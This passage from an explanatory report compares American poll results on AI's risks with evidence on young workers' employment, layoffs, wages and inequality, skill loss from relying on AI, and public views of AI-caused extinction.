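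Employment of older workers in exposed occupations grew, by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses.

A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same kind of data monthly, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in its sample in November 2022. About 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed groups, where the shortfall is 21 jobs for every 100 they held. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.9% of all jobs. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the loss would be hard to see in total employment, though very noticeable to someone leaving college.

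Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations among young workers fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the exposed ones. The change has therefore most affected people who were not hired, which helps explain why most employed people feel secure while expecting fewer opportunities.

The kind of AI use also seems to matter. The economists used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models, separating those that hand over a whole task from those in which a person and Claude work together. Each standard deviation increase in an occupation's share of requests that hand over a whole task was associated with about 10 points less growth in young workers' employment, and the association weakened with age. In occupations where people mostly worked together with Claude, young workers' employment showed no such decline,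 and older workers' employment grew slightly faster.

A possible reason is that AI is best at using knowledge that people have written down, such as textbook methods and standard procedures. New graduates mostly have this kind of knowledge, while experienced workers have also learned things on the job. The pattern for young workers fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because it is no longer statistically significant after allowing for education.

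### Other explanations for the shortfall

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall. One alternative explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the COVID-19 pandemic and then cut back, but the pattern remains after excluding either those companies or computer occupations. Another is that higher interest rates made firms cautious. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates include construction work, which has little exposure to AI, and adjusting for interest rates left the estimate for young workers almost unchanged.

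Differences in education may explain part of the gap. Without any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 18 points less than in the least exposed fifth. When the economists adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points, with much weaker statistical support. The payroll records can't be used to determine which estimate is better. The smaller one is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt new graduates. But if AI harms graduates because it can do what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better.

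Timing provides evidence for both sides. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the main objection, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends already differed before then. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 or so came after late 2022 and took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal doesn't explain. According to the Stanford dashboard, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of adjustments, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

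The shortfall may also be smaller nationally. ADP's clients in the study are mostly larger firms, with more exposed jobs than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

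### Studies that find little effect

Researchers who look at the whole workforce have mostly found little change. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* presents a Budget Lab at Yale study that followed the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most threatened occupations should have shrunk, but the study found broad stability. Its method would miss changes within occupations, such as a law firm keeping its lawyers but hiring fewer beginners, and its data end in 2025, before the most capable models came out.

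The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also describes research on freelancers, whose clients can change their spending from week to week. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other researchers found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. These findings are the first solid sign of the pattern in the worked example, in which some occupations lose work and others gain it from the same technology.

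Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites his result along with one by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total wages had grown on average in more exposed sectors but declined where AI replaced workers more directly. These results are compatible with the payroll study. The household survey has few people of any one age in any one occupation, so noise could easily hide a loss of under 1% of jobs, mostly among the young.

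### Layoffs and unemployment in late 2026

Layoff announcements are more alarming, though they reflect what employers say. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the firm's data, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. That was 21% of all announced cuts, and 160% more than in the same period of 2025.

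Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, nevertheless counted fewer announced job cuts in total: 692,510 through November, down 41% from the same months of 2025. This offers little reassurance about AI, because more than half of the drop came from a 92% fall in government cuts, which were exceptionally high in 2025. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than a year earlier.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for layoffs whether or not it caused them. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the research company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. A plan without that detail gives little reason to believe that AI is the cause.

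The monthly figures also swing widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and were linking it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such an announcement may include jobs that will exist for several more years.

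*The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that 163.6 million people were at work in the United States in November. Even if every attribution to AI were correct, 142,393 lost jobs would be less than 0.1% of that total. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and among college graduates aged 25 and over it was 2.4%, down from 2.9%. A wave of job losses among office workers should have raised the graduate rate.

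Unemployment fell because the labor force, which counts people who are working or looking for work, shrank by about a million. Slightly fewer people had jobs than a year before. Employers added 67,000 jobs a month on average over the year to October and cut 6,000 in November. The number of people out of work for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, so there is little sign of rising layoffs. Employers were mostly keeping their staff and hiring slowly, which makes it harder to find a first job, whatever the cause.

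These numbers give little support to people who rated job losses a high risk because they thought AI had already eliminated many jobs. But the poll question was about risk, and most respondents were presumably thinking of the future. Stable employment today doesn't show they were wrong, particularly when the models keep improving and the shortfall among young workers is growing. It does count against the idea that large losses must follow quickly once a capable model exists, because businesses have had such models for some time and have kept most of their employees.

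### Gaps between workers

Economic inequality can grow because pay gaps between workers widen, or because business owners take a larger share of the country's income, leaving a smaller share for workers. The ABC poll did not distinguish between the two, so the 54% may include people with different worries.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study of customer support that provides the best evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers. An AI assistant raised the average productivity of support staff, and novices and less skilled workers gained much more than experienced ones. The researchers think these workers gained more because the assistant passes on what the best workers do. As a hypothetical example, if an expert resolves 30 cases a day and a novice 20, an assistant that raises those numbers to 31 and 26 halves the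 gap. This would also narrow the pay gap if pay follows output.

But novices benefit from the assistant only if someone hires them. The Stanford dashboard shows that since 2022, employment has fallen noticeably among customer service representatives up to age 30 and grown among older ones. So the occupation with the best evidence that AI helps beginners now employs fewer young people. Demand may explain why. Customers don't call more often just because their calls become cheaper to answer, so when each representative can handle more calls, companies need fewer representatives. Inequality can then fall within an occupation while rising between its workers and the people who can't get hired.

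Women may lose more jobs to AI than men. In the dashboard's data, 65% of women work in the two most exposed groups of occupations, against about 51% of men. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women and 2.5% for men since ChatGPT's release. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed group, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference. The lab's researchers think most of the AI-related part comes from differences in the occupations women and men work in.

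AI could narrow the gap between well-paid and badly paid workers if it lowered pay in exposed occupations, which pay more than average, although nobody would be better off for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an argument by Autor and Thompson that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Pay may rise if AI takes over the simple parts of a job, because fewer people can do the expert work that remains, but it may fall if AI takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do the job. So far, the payroll records show little difference in base pay by exposure to AI among either young or older workers.

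These findings give little support to the fear expressed by the 54%. AI seems to help weaker workers within some jobs and may be making those jobs harder for young people to get, but the evidence does not yet show pay gaps growing across the workforce.

### Wages and profits

The argument that AI will enrich the owners of capital begins with the money employers save on wages. Suppose the industry in the worked example sells its 100,000 units for $60 million and pays 1,000 workers $50,000 each. Its owners keep the remaining $10 million, so wages make up 83% of the income. After AI raises output per worker by 25%, the industry makes the same number of units with 800 workers and saves $10 million in wages. The table ignores the cost of the AI and assumes that customers buy no more than before.

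| Who gets the saving | Sales | Total wages | Profit | Wage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million | 83% |
| Owners | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million | 67% |
| Remaining workers, through raises | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million | 83% |
| Customers, through a 20% price cut | $48 million | $40 million | $8 million | 83% |

If the owners keep the saving, their profit doubles while each remaining worker earns the same as before. A study that looked only at pay gaps between those workers would find no change. If the workers get the saving instead, each of them earns $62,500 and the split between wages and profits stays the same, but inequality grows between them and the 200 people who lost their jobs.

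People who expect owners to benefit most argue that AI weakens workers' bargaining position, since an employer who can use AI for the work has less reason to agree to a raise. Part of what employers save on labor also goes to the companies that supply the AI, chips and data centers, and so to their shareholders. Richer households own most shares, so a shift from wages to profits usually widens the gap between rich and poor. In the CBS poll, 78% said that AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said that the companies wanted to replace workers.

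Competition could prevent much of this. If many companies sell similar AI, none can charge much for it, and if the firms that use it also compete, their customers get most of the saving. Workers can also gain where AI makes their remaining tasks more valuable. The disagreement is mostly about how much competition there will be and how much work will still need a person. If AI could do nearly everything, low prices would be little help to people who had no wages and didn't own shares.

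The available evidence on this question is weak. Johnston and Makridis found that total wages grew on average in sectors more exposed to AI, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view. But wages can grow while their share of income shrinks, if profits grow faster. Average hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while prices rose 3.8% in the year to October. An hour's pay therefore bought slightly less than before, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

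ADP's records do not include profits, so the payroll study cannot show whether owners are gaining at workers' expense. Its figures for base pay also leave out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. The study therefore misses any gap these create between workers with the same base pay.

Rich and poor Americans gave similar answers about inequality in the ABC poll, but they expect different things from AI in their own lives. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, while 59% of those with incomes below $50,000 expected more harm than good. Well-off people who see a high risk of greater inequality may expect to be among those who gain.

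## Losing the ability to make decisions without AI

In the poll, 62% of adults saw a high risk that people would become unable to make their own decisions without AI. The share was 67% among adults under 50, according to ABC News. That group makes up slightly more than half of all adults, so the share among people aged 50 and over must be about 56%.

The item could describe several problems. A shopkeeper who asks an AI system how much stock to order may, after a few years, forget how to judge demand herself. Or she may still know how, but order whatever the AI suggests without checking. Or she may want to decide for herself and be unable to, because her bank and suppliers have left their own decisions to AI and no longer employ anyone who can make an exception. She could restore her judgment with practice and catch bad suggestions by taking more care, but she can do little on her own about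 how banks and suppliers work.

### Skills that fade or never develop

People keep skills by using them, and they learn new ones largely by trying, making mistakes and trying again. If AI supplies the answer, they get the result without the practice. Someone who already has the skill may become slower or less accurate, and a beginner may never learn it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of 299 science and technology students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which relying on AI weakens skills and weaker skills increase reliance. But a survey cannot show anyone's abilities declining. The survey also found that older students and those with more experience of AI did not automatically use it more responsibly.

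The largest body of evidence comes from students learning mathematics. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an on-screen graph, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. In a separate set of college placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised.

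The researchers then checked whether college students remembered the material, using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% drop would lower the share of students answering correctly from 70% to about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students got the answers from AI.

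The result on memory is less certain than the one on study time. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, and nobody recorded which students used AI. Four of the five authors also work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than AI use why students would get better at word problems when unsupervised and worse when supervised. But the data show students failing to learn something, which isn't quite the same as people losing an ability they had.

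Experiments give firmer evidence about causes, but over a much shorter time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, the researchers analyzed results from 585 people who solved fraction problems either alone or with access to GPT-5, which had the solutions. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI condition solved 71% of these problems, while people who had worked alone solved 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The first experiment found a 17-point gap in problems solved, which the researchers think may be too large because of how they excluded weak participants.

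Most people with access to GPT-5 said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The answer and hint groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The people without AI had practiced on eleven problems that many of the others had let GPT-5 solve, and some of the others may have lost patience when they had to start working. These differences could explain the gap better than forgetting would, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The experiment can't show whether the gap would last a week. Bastani and colleagues ran a longer experiment, with about 1,000 students over a semester. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, unrestricted access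 to GPT-4 improved the students' results during practice by 48% but lowered their scores on exams without it by 17%. A version that tutored students step by step did less harm.

The best-known study is much smaller. *PAUSE* (2026) describes how Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity in networks linked to memory and attention, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Stanković, Hirche and colleagues argue for a more conservative reading of the results in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026). Lower brain activity is also to be expected when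 ChatGPT is doing most of the task, and it is not evidence of lasting harm.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

Studies of doctors come closer to the poll's word "losing" because doctors already have the skill being studied. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4%. If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, so a change in patients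 or workload could explain some or all of the drop.

A newer and larger trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the percentage of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

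| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After allowing for differences between individuals, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same at the end as at the beginning. They seem to have improved permanently because those who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the final procedures.

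The trial was also large enough to suggest that a big loss is unlikely. The Polish doctors' odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.73 times their odds before it. In Norway, the 95% confidence intervals for the same ratio were 0.79 to 1.34 for less experienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones. Both intervals exclude a drop as large as the Polish one. However, Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters. In an earlier randomized trial that Sánchez describes, much of AI's benefit came from growths of 5 millimeters or less, so the Norwegian doctors could have become worse at spotting the smallest growths without changing these figures. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

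### Accepting advice without checking it

People can also keep a skill but stop using it. Checking advice takes effort, and a chatbot answers at once and usually sounds certain. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw points out that AI rarely tells users when a question is outside its field. Human advisers are more likely to show doubt, which prompts people to think again. Someone who has had ten good answers about tax from a chatbot has little reason to check the eleventh, even if it is wrong.

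Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". They tested it on 1,372 people with puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a pen and a notebook might cost $12 together, with the notebook costing $10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs $2, but it costs $1. In the first experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others. When participants consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

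People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers, though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

The chatbot still helped people on average. If it is right in a proportion *p* of cases, people with access to it should solve

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

percent of the puzzles. This is more than 45.8% whenever *p* is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people solved about 51%, which is better than they did alone. The calculation assumes that they would consult and follow the chatbot equally often however accurate it was. It also depends on the puzzles being hard. A person who would solve 90% of them alone has little to gain from good advice and much to lose from bad advice.

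AI also seems to make people less willing to admit they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions people declined to answer.

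| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3: reminders about the money | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

In the second experiment, people playing with no money at stake answered 28% of questions correctly on their own and 10% with AI, yet their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 with AI. Playing for money led people to ask the AI less often and answer more questions correctly, but they still rarely declined to answer. The last experiment is the most relevant to everyday life because search engines now often show AI answers that users didn't request.

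Both groups of researchers deliberately used AI that was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate, because following a reliable adviser is sensible and would not show whether people check its advice. The experiments therefore cannot show how many bad decisions people make because of ordinary chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly.

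Shaw and Nave found that people overruled the AI's wrong answers more often when they earned money for accuracy and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Training seems to offer less protection. In one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had taken a course on AI. Many real decisions, such as whether to accept a job, provide no quick feedback.

### When institutions can't take decisions back

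An institution can lose the ability to make decisions without AI even if every employee behaves sensibly, nobody chooses that outcome, and the AI doesn't resist correction. Suppose a benefits office has 20 caseworkers who can judge a claim unaided. It then introduces AI that drafts every decision, and new staff learn only to review the drafts. If a tenth of the remaining original caseworkers leave each year, 20 × 0.9^*t* of them will be left after *t* years, or about 12 after five years and 7 after ten. If the office needs at least 10 of them to run without AI, it will lose that ability in the seventh year.

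The office could train people again, but it would need time, money and someone who still knew how to teach them. In practice, decisions become harder to take back every year. Competition can make this worse for businesses. A firm that pays people to keep practicing work that AI does more cheaply may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The evidence on whether organizations lose the ability to make decisions without AI is indirect, because an experiment would have to follow whole organizations for many years. One warning sign is the shortfall of young workers in AI-exposed occupations, since the experienced staff of the 2040s are starting their careers now. Another is the fading of a programming team's shared understanding of its own software, which Storey calls "cognitive debt" in work described by *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Such a team would struggle to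 repair the software without AI, or to notice when AI had made a bad change.

Hospitals have trusted a system that worked badly. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. In pairs of patients where only one would develop sepsis, the model gave that patient the higher risk score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis themselves, so the hospitals had not lost the ability to decide without the model, but they would have had little warning if they had.

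Americans are wary of giving AI this kind of authority. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 74% thought AI should play a role in weather forecasting, but 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about how to govern the country. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

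### Calculators, navigation and useful delegation

People have given up skills to machines before. Many adults no longer do long division by hand or find their way with a paper map. Few seem to regret it, because calculators and navigation devices are cheap, nearly always available and usually right. One could conclude that losing a skill does harm only when the device fails or when people need the skill for something else, such as noticing the device's errors.

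Gideon Nave answers in the Wharton Executive Education article that a calculator does one specific task while the person still does the reasoning, whereas a chatbot can take over the decision itself. Navigation falls somewhere in between, since the device picks the route but the driver picks the destination. Nave's distinction is about how people use a tool, though. Someone who asks a chatbot to add up a restaurant bill is using it as a calculator, and the people who asked GPT-5 for hints did about as well afterward as those who had worked alone. The comparison with calculators is therefore reassuring only about some uses of AI.

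Delegating can also improve decisions, and the best evidence comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, doctors using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it would probably have done better by deferring to it more. Relying on AI too little can do as much harm as relying on it too much, a possibility the poll's wording doesn't allow for.

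The experiments with fraction problems, puzzles and film questions were too short to show lasting loss. This is less of a problem for the ALEKS data, which cover nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and show a lasting effect on what students learn. For adults who already have a skill, the Norwegian trial, the better of the two colonoscopy studies, supports the optimists. None of this research tracked people's ability to make ordinary personal decisions, such as those about money or family, which is probably what many respondents had in mind. The high-risk rating is easiest to defend for students who let AI do their work and for people who accept its advice without checking.

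### Other polls on thinking and dependence

An Elon University survey from May, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), found similar pessimism. In it, 55% of respondents were not confident that people would retain their ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. Given two statements about purpose, 64% chose the statement that, by replacing people in most tasks, "AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life."

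Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% expected AI to worsen "people's ability to think creatively" and 16% expected it to improve it. The survey closest to the ABC item is probably Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), which covered AI's effect on the ability to make difficult decisions. Opinion also leaned negative there but was more balanced than on creative thinking. The ABC item may have drawn a stronger response because it describes losing an ability altogether and concerns a risk rather than an expected effect.

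As with jobs, people are less gloomy about AI's effects on themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) shows that they also thought chatbots did more to help than hurt their knowledge and creativity, though adults under 30 were as likely to report harm to their creativity as help. But in the Elon survey, 39% of people who use chatbots and similar tools felt they were becoming too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts.

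Most Americans also say they don't trust AI very much. Quinnipiac University found that only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, and 81% would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey, 22% agreed that generative AI "can make the right decisions without human supervision", while 53% disagreed. This distrust should offer some protection, since participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment who trusted AI less were also less likely to follow its wrong answers. But 51% of Quinnipiac's respondents had used AI to research topics they were curious about, which means many people are relying on information they say they don't trust.

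## Human extinction

In the poll, 33% of adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. That was the lowest share for any of the five harms, 21 points below the share for economic inequality, though ABC News points out that extinction would have the most dire consequences.

Extinction is also a very strict standard. If a disease designed with AI killed nine in ten people, about 800 million would survive. Some respondents probably had disasters like that in mind anyway, since the question gave them little reason to distinguish the end of civilization from extinction.

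### Other polls on AI and extinction

Pollsters have asked Americans about this danger in many ways since 2023, and the results have ranged from 9% to 73%. The London firm Public First surveyed adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. In a Quinnipiac University poll released two weeks later, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

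Other pollsters asked how likely extinction is. In a survey by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In October 2025, 53% of adults told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely to destroy humanity. A YouGov survey in August 2025 let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

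In 2023, YouGov asked poll respondents how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled people about extinction within 10 and 50 years.

| Poll | Respondents | Answer counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | 2,545 adults, or half of them | High risk of human extinction | 33 |
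| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | "Almost certain" or "significant" risk | 37 |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Moderate risk or greater | 63 |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults | Very concerned | 38 |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned | 73 |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27 |
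| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | AI is among the three likeliest causes | 16 |
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned | 46 |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Expect extinction from AI within 10 years | 9 |

The three polls from September and October 2026 look far apart mainly because they count different answers. ABC News counts only the top answer, "high risk". The nearest equivalents are the 37% in the Politico poll who called the risk significant or almost certain, and the 38% in the Quinnipiac poll who were very concerned. Public First's published margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it seems not to account for weighting. With a realistic allowance for weighting, the gap between ABC's 33% and Politico's 37%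 could be due to chance.

The 63% and 73% include people who gave middle answers. About a quarter of Politico's respondents saw a moderate risk, and about a third of Quinnipiac's were somewhat concerned. ABC News does not report how many people gave a middle answer on extinction. If roughly 30% did, its total would be almost the same as Politico's.

People can also rate extinction a high risk because it would be so terrible, even if they think it is unlikely. This may be why The Argument's 27% is lower than the ABC poll's 33%, though The Argument surveyed only registered voters, and did so four months earlier.

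The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll is harder to reconcile with The Argument's 27%, because both pollsters counted people who thought the outcome likely. The difference is much too large to be sampling error, and growing worry can't explain it because the higher figure is seven months older. Some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining human society without killing everyone. The Yahoo/YouGov respondents had also answered at least ten other questions about AI before this one, including whether they had ever mistaken something made by AI for the real thing.

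The figure is much lower when the question sets a time limit. In the Rethink Priorities poll, only 9% expected extinction within 10 years, though more expected it within 50. The figure is also lower when people compare AI with other dangers. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes of extinction, 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous would still leave it out if three other dangers seemed worse.

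### Concern without urgency

Few of the people who expect AI to cause human extinction treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. Overall, 6% of voters ranked AI in their top two, so only about a third of that 6% thought it likely to end humanity, not much more than the share among all voters.

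Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The 2023 polls fit this explanation. That year, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

These people may mean what they say. Someone can believe that a disaster is likely but also that it is decades away or that their vote won't prevent it. But many people have probably never thought about the question before a pollster asks it, so their answers can easily change with the wording.

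### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, a month before Ipsos began its interviews, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and "self-improving" means it would help build its own successors.

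Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he himself estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

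Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgment, and people who think AI is dangerous are more likely than others to choose to work in alignment. His statement about the missing plan deserves more weight, because he was describing his own field and the admission was awkward for his employer. His estimate also shows how the answers in the polls can be consistent. Anyone who agreed that the chance was a little over 10% would have good reason to tell ABC that the risk was high and to tell The Argument that extinction was not likely.

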